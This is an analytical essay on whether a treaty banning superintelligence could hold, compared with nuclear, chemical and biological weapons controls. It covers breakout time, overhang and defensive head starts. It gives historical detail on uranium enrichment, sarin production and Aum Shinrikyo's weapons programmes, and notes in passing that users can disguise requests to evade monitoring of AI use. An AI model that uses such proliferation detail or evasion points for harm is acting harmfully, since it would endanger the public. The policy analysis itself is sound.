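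The draft requires a country to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours, but only after the Executive Council agrees by consensus. The United States or China could therefore veto an inspection on its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand inspections that the inspected country can't refuse, but no member has ever used this right.

Failures would also be hard to undo. Inspectors who find hidden chips can remove them, but they can't make people forget a better training method. Barnett rates continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse. Even after a ban had held for five years, a single publication could erase much of what it had gained.

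### The cost to science and to other uses of AI

Under the draft, governments would have to stop professors from teaching some kinds of computer science. The technical body could also add topics to the banned list as conditions changed, so researchers would not know what might become illegal. Scher warns that governments could misuse the enforcement measures to carry out political repression, suppress legitimate research or expand surveillance.

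Scher and colleagues answer that unrestricted development is the greater threat to freedom, because perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligence. This argument is less convincing to someone who thinks superintelligence is unlikely or decades away, because they would see the ban as doing definite harm now to prevent a danger that may never arise.

The exemption for particular applications would protect less than it seems to. FlashAttention speeds up the training of both medical models and chatbots, and other cheaper ways to train a medical model may also work for a chatbot. The restrictions on chip research would also keep data centres using more electricity than necessary. Safety research can also make models more capable. Training models on human ratings of their answers was partly meant to make them safer, but it also made them much more useful. Scher suggests that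 researchers in sensitive fields register their plans for review, but he admits that the effects of research are inherently hard to predict.

### Research done by AI systems

Interviews and job records are of little use if AI systems do the research. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well AI models choose experiments and interpret the results. They gave models and human experts the same eight research problems, such as selecting training data or training a language model. A separate AI system wrote all the code, so the comparison measured judgement rather than programming skill. Each attempt could use one H100 for up to 40 hours.

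They recruited 24 experts, with at least two for each problem, and compared the models with the best expert attempt. Their measure of efficiency was

compute multiplier = compute the expert needed ÷ compute the model needed to reach the same score

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the cost per attempt. The multiplier of the leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The quality of the final results, regardless of the compute used, doubled about every 15 months and did not accelerate in the same way.

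The experiments in each attempt could use at most about 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, little more than 1% of the amount that requires approval under the draft treaty. An AI system could therefore do this kind of research without crossing any of the treaty's limits. With a multiplier of 2.3, it could also get more than twice as much out of a capped amount of compute as a human expert could.

Jaffe and Sherburn designed their tasks to give quick, clear feedback, which much real research lacks. Small tasks also can't show whether AI systems are good at picking methods that work at scale, and METR's data on record attempts showed no clear speed-up despite contributions from AI systems. Even so, Jaffe and Sherburn's results seriously weaken the argument that governments can slow progress by watching a few thousand people.

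Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers what might happen if AI systems did all AI research while the supply of chips stayed fixed. Each improvement takes more work as the easy discoveries run out, but better AI systems can also do more research. Forethought compared past growth in software efficiency with growth in the number of researchers, and found that efficiency had probably grown faster. If that continued, progress would speed up even without new chips. The main obstacles are limited compute for experiments and the months it takes to train each new model, though Forethought thinks researchers might find ways around both.

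A treaty that freezes compute would not by itself prevent this. But Forethought's scenario involves a leading company that can run far more AI researchers than there are human researchers today. Sixteen H100s couldn't run that many, and they don't have enough memory to hold even one copy of the strongest open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. The danger from small clusters is therefore limited until smaller models become good at research. A secret state data centre with stolen weights is a much more serious risk.

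The draft leaves existing models in use, so its starting date matters a great deal. If those models can already do most AI research by then, a hidden project needs only chips, not experts. Scher suggests that inspectors monitor what people ask AI models to do, or allow chips to run only approved models. Governments could also limit computer code to 5% of a new model's training data to make the model worse at research. Intrusive monitoring of AI systems raises fewer objections than intrusive monitoring of people, but it works only on chips that inspectors know about, and users can disguise their requests.

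### American control of nuclear information

Scher and colleagues cite the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 as a precedent. The Act made all information about building atomic weapons or producing their fuel secret until the Atomic Energy Commission cleared it for publication. This "born secret" rule applied even to ideas from private researchers who had never seen a government document. Congress loosened the rules in 1954 so that companies could build nuclear power stations.

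American courts have never settled whether banning the publication of information about nuclear weapons violates the right to free speech. In 1979, the government tried to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case after others published similar information, so the Supreme Court never ruled on it. A law against publishing AI research would face the same free-speech challenge.

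Secrecy probably delayed other countries, but not for long. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, four years after the United States, with help from spies in the American programme. Historians generally think the spies saved it a year or two, so perfect secrecy might have delayed the test by roughly that much longer. The 1946 act also cut off Britain, whose scientists had helped to build the American bomb, but Britain tested its own in 1952.

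By the 1960s, secrecy no longer protected the basic design of a nuclear bomb. In an experiment that ended in 1967, the US weapons laboratory at Livermore asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb using only public information. They produced a design that the laboratory considered credible. Obtaining enough plutonium or enriched uranium remained much harder than learning how to use it, and controls on those materials did more than secrecy to keep most countries from getting bombs.

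A compute-based ban would depend on controlling AI chips much as nuclear controls depend on fissile material, but leaked information would do more damage to the AI ban. A physicist who learned how a bomb worked still needed kilograms of fissile material, whereas a developer who learns a better training method needs fewer chips. Governments would also be starting AI secrecy late, since researchers have already published the Transformer and many of its improvements.

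The nuclear rules also had a different purpose from the AI proposal. American laboratories kept developing better bombs and hid the results from others, while Scher and colleagues want the most dangerous AI research to stop everywhere. The nuclear case therefore suggests that secrecy might delay a capable state by a year or two, but it is no evidence that governments could cut research to a tenth of its former level.

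## Weapons bans that faced cheaper production

Controls on plutonium and enriched uranium did more than secrecy to slow the spread of nuclear weapons, yet enriching uranium also became much cheaper. If a possession ban had to fail once its object was cheap to make, most states would have nuclear, chemical or biological weapons by now, and most don't. Cost is only one of the things a government or group weighs before it breaks a ban. It has reason to hold back as long as

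value of the weapon < cost of making it + chance of being caught × punishment + damage to reputation

Cheaper production reduces only the cost term, so a ban can survive a steep fall in price if the weapon isn't worth much to its owner or if the other terms are large.

### Uranium enrichment after the centrifuge

To make a bomb from uranium, a state has to enrich it by raising the share of the isotope uranium-235. During the Second World War, the United States built a plant at Oak Ridge that did this by forcing uranium gas through porous barriers. According to R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear scientist at MIT quoted in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025), the plant had 12,000 workers at its wartime peak, covered 44 acres under one roof and used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit.

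The gas centrifuge, which separates the isotopes by spinning the gas very fast, changed this. By the 1960s, a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a plant that enriched enough uranium for one bomb a year. The plant would fit in a school cafeteria and run on one diesel generator. Kemp estimated that such a plant might cost as little as $20 million in 2014.

Centrifuge plants are also hard to find. Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008), in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, calculate that a plant uses about 160 watts per square metre, much like a restaurant, compared with 10,000 for the older kind of plant. So little gas leaks that inspectors can't detect it from more than a few kilometres away. Even a declared plant is a risk, because its owner could switch from reactor fuel to weapons material within days. A plant that fuels a single power reactor could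 produce enough material for dozens of bombs a year.

American officials were warned of this early. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* describes a study in which Union Carbide, a government contractor, found that even a relatively underdeveloped country could secretly build a small centrifuge plant.

Kemp (2014) argues in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* that nearly all states could now build a basic centrifuge without foreign help or controlled materials. He studied the history of about 20 centrifuge programmes. According to MIT News' *3 Questions*, he also interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries and concluded that the technical barrier had disappeared during the 1970s and 1980s. Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the International Atomic Energy Agency, reports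 in his review *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* that 13 of the 20 states that built enrichment plants did so without outside help. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) gives the number as 14.

Managing a centrifuge programme stayed hard, and Kemp thinks Libya, and possibly Iraq, failed because their institutions couldn't run the research. He would keep export controls, since they slow such states down and make the best centrifuges harder to build. But he wants governments to pay more attention to why a state might want a bomb.

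The ban held up much better than the technology would suggest. Only nine states had nuclear weapons in 2014. Italy and Sweden had developed centrifuges but not weapons, and Kemp notes that most countries able to build a bomb have not done so. He credits their economic and security ties with countries such as the United States, as well as a widespread view that responsible states do without nuclear weapons. Jenkins counts nine members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty known or suspected to have done secret nuclear work, and most of them gave it up well before they had a weapon. The clearest failure is North Korea, which left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

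Kemp's evidence is convincing on the states that had centrifuges but built no bombs, because a lack of technology can't explain their restraint. It gives weaker support to the claim that supply controls did little. Pakistan copied European designs, and Iran and Libya bought Pakistani parts and blueprints on the black market. These states would have had less reason to take such risks if centrifuges were easy to build without help.

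The cost of enrichment also fell slowly compared with the compute needed for AI. Even a thousandfold fall between 1945 and 2014 would be only about 1.1× a year, while *C*, the least compute that reaches a given capability, probably falls between 3× and 10× a year. Governments had decades to build the alliances and treaties that Kemp credits.

### Nerve agents and the states that gave them up

German chemists discovered the first nerve agents in the 1930s, but a country no longer needs an advanced chemical industry to make them. Iraq built a large chemical weapons programme in the 1980s with technology from Western companies. Zanders (1999), in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*, cautions that these weapons seem cheap and easy mainly because analysts compare them with nuclear ones. An army also needs an agent it can store for years, handle safely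 and spread where it intends. Few toxic chemicals meet all three conditions.

Even so, most states that had chemical weapons gave them up. In July 2023, the OPCW confirmed that the United States had destroyed the last stockpiles declared by members of the Chemical Weapons Convention (OPCW, 2023). The convention has 193 members, and Jakob's *Chemical weapon control and disarmament* lists only Israel, Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan as non-members.

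Chemical weapons were much easier to ban because the great powers no longer thought they needed them. In May 1991, President George H. W. Bush promised that the United States would give them up, even for retaliation, once the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect. Zanders links the decision to the Gulf War, in which new conventional weapons had defeated Iraq so thoroughly that chemical ones seemed obsolete. Gas clouds can also drift far beyond their target, which limits their military value.

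The ban has not stopped every government. SIPRI's *Chemical weapons and security threats* reports that Syria joined the convention in 2013, declared a programme for destruction and then used chemical weapons several times from 2014 onwards. Members tried and failed for a decade to make Syria comply. Kemp had cited the collapse of regimes that built chemical weapons as a reason for others to hold back, but Syria's government survived until the end of 2024, which suggests that stigma works slowly against a ruler fighting for survival.

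The Japanese religious sect Aum Shinrikyo showed that a private group could make and use chemical weapons. Its chemical programme employed about 80 people under a scientist with advanced training and cost up to $30 million by some estimates. The sect designed a plant to make thousands of kilograms of sarin, a nerve agent, each year, but an accident put it out of service. In 1994 the sect killed seven people in Matsumoto. Its attack on the Tokyo subway the following year killed 13 and injured more than 5,800, according to Japan's Ministry of Justice. The two attacks killed far fewer people than the sect had wanted.

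Some analysts find the case less reassuring. A study led by Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, found that the sect often bungled its work but still succeeded through persistence, according to Fox News. It had time to keep trying because the police missed the signs, though neighbours had repeatedly complained of strange smells from its compound.

Police had earlier interrupted the sect's weapons work by accident. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* describes how they arrested three of its leaders over a fraudulent land purchase in 1990. The sect took the arrests as a sign that a raid was coming and dismantled its chemical and biological facilities. After the subway attack, police arrested more than 200 members, and the prosecutions that followed ended the weapons programme. Japan executed the leader and 12 followers in 2018.

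### DNA synthesis and laboratory skill

Companies that make DNA to order charged roughly $10 for each letter of genetic code around 2000, and less than 10 cents by the early 2020s. This drop in price raised fears that anyone could soon make a dangerous virus. Experts had issued similar warnings about new biological tools since the 1980s.

The skill needed to use the DNA did not become easier to acquire as quickly as the DNA became cheaper. In *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) examined past programmes, including the American and Soviet ones, and found that information and expert staff were not enough for success. Much of the necessary knowledge is tacit, meaning that people learn it through practice and from colleagues and can't fully write it down. In a later book of the same name, based partly on interviews with former weapons scientists, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley explains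 that this knowledge matters so much in biology because living organisms react to small changes in handling and behave unpredictably. As a result, even generously funded programmes rarely achieved what their sponsors expected.

Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme fits her account. Bleek reports that the sect spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons, and that the head of its biological work had studied virology at doctoral level but had little practical experience with bacteria. The sect probably never obtained a harmful strain. It produced hundreds of tonnes of liquid and sprayed it around Tokyo without making anyone ill, as far as investigators know. One member fell into a tank of the liquid and was unharmed. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, also sees the failure of such a rich and motivated group as evidence that mass-casualty attacks are harder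 than people assume. Danzig, quoted in CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), said that working with bacteria requires a "hands-on feel", whereas in chemistry a trained person can follow a recipe. Bleek warns, however, that the sect's incompetence contributed to its failure as much as the difficulty of the task did, and that a later group might be more careful.

The Biological Weapons Convention has worked less well than one would guess from the small number of attacks. The Soviet Union joined it and then secretly ran an enormous weapons programme for almost two decades. The convention has no inspectorate, so nobody can be sure how well its members comply today.

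AI models might replace some of the missing skill by answering a beginner's questions, and they already do this very well on written tests. METR (2026) notes that OpenAI's o3, released in early 2025, beat 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. In another experiment, beginners with AI models were about four times as accurate on written biosecurity problems as beginners with only the internet.

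Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether this advantage carries over to a real laboratory. They gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience eight weeks to work with a harmless virus on tasks resembling those needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the internet and the best AI models of summer 2025, with the developers' safety filters switched off. The others had only the internet.

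| Result | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant. After pooling all the tasks, the team estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). The group with AI also got further through the work, with more people completing 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows how to handle equipment.

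Experts and skilled forecasters had expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the other group to finish. So few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the odds of finishing. It also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which would make a real project harder, and tested only beginners working alone. The models it used are now more than a year old. The trial supports Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's view that written knowledge isn't enough, but it can't show that this barrier will remain with better models or for people with more training. In a 2024 George Mason University podcast, she argued that AI tools would create problems of their own that users would need new expertise to solve.

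### Why these bans might be a good precedent

In all three cases, production became cheap or already was, yet most states did not build the weapon. An AI ban would therefore not necessarily collapse once *C* fell far enough. *C* determines who could build the banned system, but how many of them would want to depends on the other terms in the inequality.

Those other terms could favour a ban on superintelligence. A system that its makers can't control would be worse than useless to them, just as a germ that infects its owner's own population is a poor weapon. Governments that came to believe this would have a selfish reason to comply. They could also make development a crime, as UN Security Council Resolution 1540 required them to do for private trade in weapons of mass destruction. Most companies and investors would obey such a law, even if a sect would not.

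The need for skill would also protect the ban for a while, because an inexperienced group would waste money on failed runs. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that researchers also look to nuclear history for help where formal verification is too difficult, particularly to its examples of shared norms, openness between rivals and expert communities that stay in contact across borders.

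The weak point of a ban on superintelligence is its reliance on the belief that superintelligence would be uncontrollable. A government that expects to control it will see it as the most valuable weapon ever built, and a company that expects to control it will see an enormous source of profit. Generals already know that nerve gas drifts with the wind, but AI researchers still disagree about whether anyone could control a superintelligence. Chemical weapons also became taboo after armies had used them in the First World War, whereas governments would have to renounce superintelligence before seeing what it does.

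### Where the comparison breaks down

Even supporters of the nuclear comparison accept that it is imperfect. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) uses it partly because AI researchers already understand the basics of nuclear deterrence, which makes the danger easier to explain. Their familiarity with deterrence is no reason to expect an AI ban to last as long as nuclear ones.

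Commercial value is a major difference between AI and weapons. Finke observes that AI limits would address catastrophic risks, as weapons treaties do, but would also sacrifice income, as environmental agreements do. The centrifuge is also commercially valuable, and Wood and colleagues call it "essentially impossible to abandon" because it is the cheapest way to make reactor fuel. Many states insist on their right to build one even though buying fuel abroad usually costs less. Paying triple the market price for enrichment would raise the cost of nuclear power by less than 10%, a small increase in exchange for a secure supply.

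The nuclear ban forbids bombs but permits centrifuges, which have civilian uses. A bomb has almost none, so a peaceful country loses almost nothing by going without one. An AI system above the permitted level might be able to design drugs or run a company as well as carry out an attack, and its owner would lose all of those abilities by giving it up.

Physical traces help enforce a ban at first, but they could fade much faster than they did for uranium. Sastry and colleagues' figures for a large cluster imply that each H100 draws about 1.25 kilowatts before cooling. A run on 100,000 of them needs about 125 megawatts, which is as hard to hide as Oak Ridge. A run on 100 needs 125 kilowatts, which one diesel generator could supply, as with Kemp's centrifuge plant. For runs of the same length, the compute needed would fall this far in three years if it dropped 10× a year, or in a little over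 six at 3×. Uranium enrichment took about two decades to shrink that much. A hidden cluster also produces no strange smells like those that neighbours reported in Japan, where the police failed to act on the reports.

The need for tacit skill makes a model harder to build, but it doesn't stop people from using a copy. Each country that wants a bomb has to obtain its own uranium, and a sect that uses up its sarin has to make more. A trained model contains the results of its developers' skill, so one group that successfully violates the ban could supply many others that could never have built the system themselves.

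The number of actors also matters. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025) compares AI with past arms control on eight dimensions and rates it less favourable on most of them, though the ratings are one person's judgement. The paper also explains a result from game theory. If the gain from breaking an agreement is fixed and everyone shares the harm, each participant's temptation to break it grows with the number of participants, because each bears a smaller part of the damage. This applies well to cybercrime but less well to superintelligence, which might kill its builders along with everyone else.

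As more organisations become able to build a banned system, it becomes more likely that at least one will, even if none is more tempted than before. Suppose each has a 1% chance of building it in a given year, independently of the others. With 20 organisations, there is an 82% chance that they all comply that year. With 100, the chance is 37%, and with 1,000 it is less than one in 20,000. The restraint that Kemp describes involved a few dozen governments with allies, trade and reputations to protect. A falling *C* would add private groups that have none of these, and diplomacy can do little to change their motives.

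How much this matters depends on how many violations the world can survive. The Non-Proliferation Treaty outlasted North Korea's departure, and the Chemical Weapons Convention outlasted Syria's attacks, because the harm was limited and other states could respond. A similar record would be a success for a ban on tools that help criminals break into computer networks, but a ban on superintelligence might fail completely the first time anyone broke it.

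## What a ban can still achieve when its lifetime is limited

A ban that will eventually fail can still be worth having if people make good use of the time it gains. That time depends on how long the ban holds and how much warning governments get when somebody breaks it. Arms control experts measure this warning as breakout time, and the best-known example is the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran.

### Breakout time in the Iran deal

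Breakout time usually means how long a country would need to produce enough material for one nuclear bomb. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program* (2020), analysts often take this to be 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. For a country with centrifuges,

breakout time = enrichment work still to do ÷ enrichment work done per month

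Starting with partly enriched uranium shortens the time a great deal, because enriching uranium to 20% uranium-235 takes about 90% of the effort needed to reach the 90% used in weapons. Before an interim deal in 2013, Iran had about 200 kilograms of uranium gas at 20% and more than 10,000 working centrifuges, and its breakout time was two to three months.

John Kerry, then US Secretary of State, promised that a final deal would extend this to "a minimum of a year", as the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015) recounts. The deal limited both parts of the fraction. Iran could enrich uranium with only 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest type for ten years, and could keep no more than 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium gas for 15 years, as the Arms Control Association's *Appendix D* explains. The one-year figure does not appear in the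 deal, but negotiators chose the limits to produce it, so that other countries could detect a rush for a bomb and respond before Iran finished.

The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits the following year. By June 2020, its breakout time had fallen to three to six months. US officials later concluded that even restoring the old limits would give a breakout time of less than 12 months, according to Iran International's *US Officials*. By then Iran had experience with hundreds of more advanced centrifuges, and restoring the limits would not remove that knowledge.

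Breakout estimates also depend on inspections. The deal expired in October 2025, four months after Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. Ynetnews' *IAEA has been unable to inspect Iran's nuclear facilities hit in war* (2026) reported in June that the International Atomic Energy Agency had no information on Iran's stock of enriched uranium. In November, the agency did not know the exact location of an underground site in Isfahan or whether it held nuclear material, according to The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026). Without those facts, nobody can calculate a breakout time with confidence.

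The measure has other limits. It describes what a country could do, not what it intends. In 2020 the US government still judged that Iran had not decided to build a bomb. American intelligence agencies also thought that if Iran did try, it would more likely use a secret plant than the declared plants the estimate was based on.

### A breakout time for AI

A proposal from September 2026 would set an AI limit in the same way. It defines dangerous AI as AI that can improve itself without human help or carry out a biological attack. The permitted level would be low enough that a skilled, well-funded team would need two to three years to get from there to dangerous AI. This margin is deliberately generous because the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of three and governments would need at least a year to react.

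This is more useful than a bare compute limit in one respect, because it makes drafters ask whether

time to detect + time to decide + time to act < breakout time

For a hidden project that already has the necessary methods, a simple estimate is

breakout time = *C* ÷ operations the project can run per month

*C* is again the least compute that reaches the banned capability. It keeps falling, whereas the amount of uranium in a bomb changes little from year to year. Suppose the treaty starts with a breakout time of 30 months and the hidden project's chips stay the same. The table shows the breakout time in months after one and two years, depending on how much restrictions slow research.

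| Speed of progress | *a* = 3, year 1 | *a* = 3, year 2 | *a* = 10, year 1 | *a* = 10, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 10 | 3 | 3 | 0.3 |
| Half | 17 | 10 | 9 | 3 |
| A tenth | 27 | 24 | 24 | 19 |

If research slowed to a tenth of its former speed, the breakout time would stay above one year for about eight years at *a* = 3 and four years at *a* = 10. In the other cases, it would drop below a year within two years. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires a chip register about every three months, so a project with a breakout time of three months could start and finish before the next register was due.

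The starting figure of 30 months would also be little better than a guess. Analysts' estimates for Iran's advanced centrifuges differed by no more than a factor of two, but nobody knows *C* for superintelligence to within a factor of ten. If *C* were a tenth of what the drafters assumed, the breakout time would be three months even on the first day of the ban.

The September proposal would lower the permitted level if a training method leaked, destroying the strongest permitted models if necessary. If someone released a model above that level, the treaty authority would cut the number of chips that anyone may hold. But inspectors can't verify that a company has deleted every copy of a model and, as the proposal acknowledges, a treaty can't push developers back below the level of the best open-weight models. The proposal suggested destroying Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, among other models.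 By December, according to Raschka's figures, anyone could download a model that matched a score Fable 5.1 had reached three months earlier.

Permitted models also make breakout faster by helping with research. Researchers can use a capable model to build a better one, whereas enriched uranium doesn't speed up further enrichment. The proposal therefore expects the last stretch before a dangerous capability to take less time than the stretch before it. Jaffe and Sherburn found that Claude Opus 5.5 got 2.3 times as much out of experimental compute as the best human experts. If a hidden project spent its whole 30 months on experiments limited by compute, that advantage alone would cut the time to 13 months.

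Real research is less tidy than those experiments. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) report that AI agents did badly in their first tests of open-ended research, and that expert reviewers firmly rejected the agents' papers. The researchers plan to repeat the tests with better models. A treaty body would have to do the same and recalculate the breakout time whenever the results improved.

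An AI ban would also lack a delay that helped in Iran's case. After producing the uranium for a weapon, Iran would have needed perhaps another year to build one. The owner of a trained model can start using it immediately, even if it needs further tuning and testing.

So a breakout time of two to three years is a sensible aim, but too uncertain to write into law as a measured quantity. It would also require the parties to accept heavy constraints. Carnegie Endowment (2025) quotes the arms control scholar Steven Miller as saying that no state had ever willingly accepted as many constraints as Iran did. Iran accepted them in return for relief from sanctions, and neither the United States nor China faces comparable pressure.

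### How governments could lose the option of a ban

Governments that don't want a ban today might want one later. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett lists 15 developments that would make a later ban harder or impossible, and grades each by how easily governments could reverse it.

| Reversibility | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Continued algorithmic progress; new kinds of AI or much heavier use of inference; creation of a catastrophically dangerous model; release of such a model; release of a model that can spread and run without human help |
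| Difficult | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chip production; training spread over many small sites; failure of research restrictions; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical changes |
| Reversible | Ways around chip monitoring; political influence of AI companies; states' refusal to allow inspections; weak deterrence |

Nearly everything in the top row is information, which nobody can take back once it has spread. Algorithmic progress also continues by default, whereas a company has to choose to release a dangerous model. Barnett thinks governments would probably need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months.

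The developments also make one another worse. Each gain in efficiency weakens a ban more when many chips are untracked, because small hidden clusters reach *C* sooner. If research restrictions fail, developers may find better algorithms and ways to spread training over many sites, and either could lead to a dangerous model. A model that can do AI research would then make the remaining research restrictions much less effective.

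A development can therefore have permanent results even if it is later reversed. A state that refuses inspections may allow them two years later, but that won't help if someone has trained a dangerous model by then.

Barnett wants governments to act early because nobody knows where the points of no return are. Governments can't tell, for example, how many untracked chips would be too many. They could require new chips to report their location in order to work, and encourage small customers to rent computing power instead of buying chips. They could also keep chipmaking equipment out of countries unlikely to cooperate, and require developers to report dangerous capabilities.

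The grades are Barnett's own judgement, and he works for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a ban. His argument for acting before the danger is clear is persuasive for measures that impose little burden, such as location reporting. It is weaker for more burdensome ones, because the same reasoning could justify almost any restriction at any time. The less burdensome measures also do little to slow the fall in *C*, so they preserve the option of a ban only for a while.

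### Whether a pause would end in a sudden jump

Some critics think a temporary ban could make things worse. Companies might buy more chips and learn better methods during the ban, then use them all at once when it ends. People in the field call this stored potential an overhang. AI would pass quickly through the most dangerous levels, leaving researchers and governments little time to learn from each one.

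AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that a jump can occur only if the limit ends suddenly or someone evades it, and only if developers can then catch up to where they would have been without it. Full catch-up is unlikely, because companies learn from each large training run before they attempt a bigger one. They also lose revenue, investment and user data during a pause. AI Impacts expects partial catch-up but doesn't know how much.

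How large the jump could be depends on what the ban restricts. Suppose frontier methods become 3× as efficient each year and the world's computing capacity grows 2.6× a year. If a three-year ban stopped large training runs but slowed neither chip production nor research, developers could then start a run 18 times larger with methods 27 times as efficient. Effective compute would rise about 475-fold in one step. At the recent pace, with the largest runs growing 4× a year, that increase would take about two and a half years.

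Slowing research to a tenth of its former speed would reduce the jump to about 24-fold, or a little over a year of ordinary progress. Most of the remaining jump comes from chips. In the plan Barnett describes, monitored data centres could keep buying chips and running existing models on them. Slowing those purchases would shrink the jump further but also make the ban more expensive for people who use AI.

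These figures are upper limits because they assume developers could use all the new capacity immediately. AI Impacts suggests replacing a limit that expires with one that rises gradually, or with safety tests for large runs. Either would deal with most of the problem if governments ended the ban in an orderly way.

A ban that fails because someone evades it is harder to plan for. The violator would probably have a small cluster, and most of the stored chips would still be in monitored data centres. But a government that learned of a rival's secret project might abandon the ban immediately and let its own companies use everything they had. Pilz and colleagues add that a pause is likely to work only while few actors can reach the dangerous capability, and that the number who can reach it grows as the pause goes on. A longer ban gives people more time to prepare but may therefore end with more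 competitors.

### Building defences before a capability spreads

If a dangerous capability will spread eventually, the developers who reach it first can use the time before poorer groups catch up to help others prepare. They could test for the danger, warn the government and use their stronger models to build defences. The clearest example so far is the head start that defenders got from Claude Mythos Preview.

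This approach depends on the size of the lead. A leading company may be years ahead of an individual but only months ahead of a rich company or a state. Defenders may also need legal permission, for example to let an AI system act on its own inside a sensitive network. To detect AI-driven manipulation, they might have to monitor private messages, which many people would reject.

A developer's lead disappears when more compute stops bringing useful improvement. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so the best developers had almost no room to improve and others could catch up. Pilz and colleagues point out that a leader could still run many more copies of its model. That would help it search millions of programs for flaws, but perhaps not solve a problem that no single copy can solve.

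In some fields, attack may be much easier than defence. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts protein structures, which might fail to find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker model. Advanced models are also no use for defence if their developers can't control them.

Under a possession ban, law-abiding defenders would have weaker models than a violator. But they would still have most of the world's chips, so they could run many copies of their models. They could also use protections that need no advanced AI, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and controlling laboratory equipment. For software vulnerabilities, a few months' delay with heavy investment in repairs seems better than a long ban that nobody can enforce. The case for a longer delay is stronger for biological weapons, because a government can't fix weaknesses in the human body the way a company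 fixes flaws in its software.

### Whether developers on small budgets catch up

How long a leader can protect others depends on whether its advantage lasts. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* compares a developer that spends the same amount every year with one that keeps spending more. Both benefit from better algorithms and cheaper chips. Let *g* be the yearly gain from these and *r* the yearly growth in the richer developer's spending. If both start with the same training compute *F*, the gap between their prediction errors after *t* years is

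gap = *A* × *F*^(−α) × (*g*^(−α*t*) − (*r* × *g*)^(−α*t*))

Both terms in the brackets shrink towards zero, so the gap first widens and then closes. Halving the error takes roughly 90 times the compute, which makes α about 0.15. If *r* is 3.5, the recent growth in the cost of the largest runs, and chips improve 1.3× a year, the gap would widen for about three and a half years if *a* is 3, and for about two years if *a* is 10.

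The same pattern holds for any measure with a maximum, such as the share of exam questions a model gets right. On a measure without a maximum, the richer developer can keep its advantage indefinitely. Chess has both kinds of measure. A program on a cheap phone can now beat the world champion, so a better program gains almost nothing against human opponents, but it can still beat the program on the phone.

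Whether a compute advantage appears to last can also depend on how skill is measured. If a task consists of many steps that must all succeed, halving the error rate at each step roughly doubles the length of task a model can complete. A developer with 90 times its rival's compute, and therefore half the error rate per step, could always handle tasks about twice as long, even after both models' error rates on short tasks had become too small to notice.

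Many dangerous capabilities have a threshold. Once a model can reliably guide a beginner through making a weapon, a better model adds little harm. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* concludes that controls on compute only delay access to such capabilities, because developers with small budgets eventually cross the same threshold. Other dangers depend on which side is more capable, such as an attack on a network whose defenders respond in real time. In these contests, the stronger side may keep its advantage however capable the weaker side becomes.

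A leader's head start is therefore most useful in contests, where the outcome depends on who has the better model, and for weaknesses that defenders can repair in advance. When an attacker only needs a model that is good enough, people need protection that works even after the attacker has one.

The analysis describes the long run and does not predict whether attackers or defenders will win. It assumes that algorithms and chips keep improving for everyone. Strong research restrictions would bring *g* closer to 1, so small developers would take much longer to catch up.

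### Making society harder to harm

Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They want governments to rely on many defences. They say the most neglected of these is resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. They accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but they don't think preserving existing institutions should be a goal in itself.

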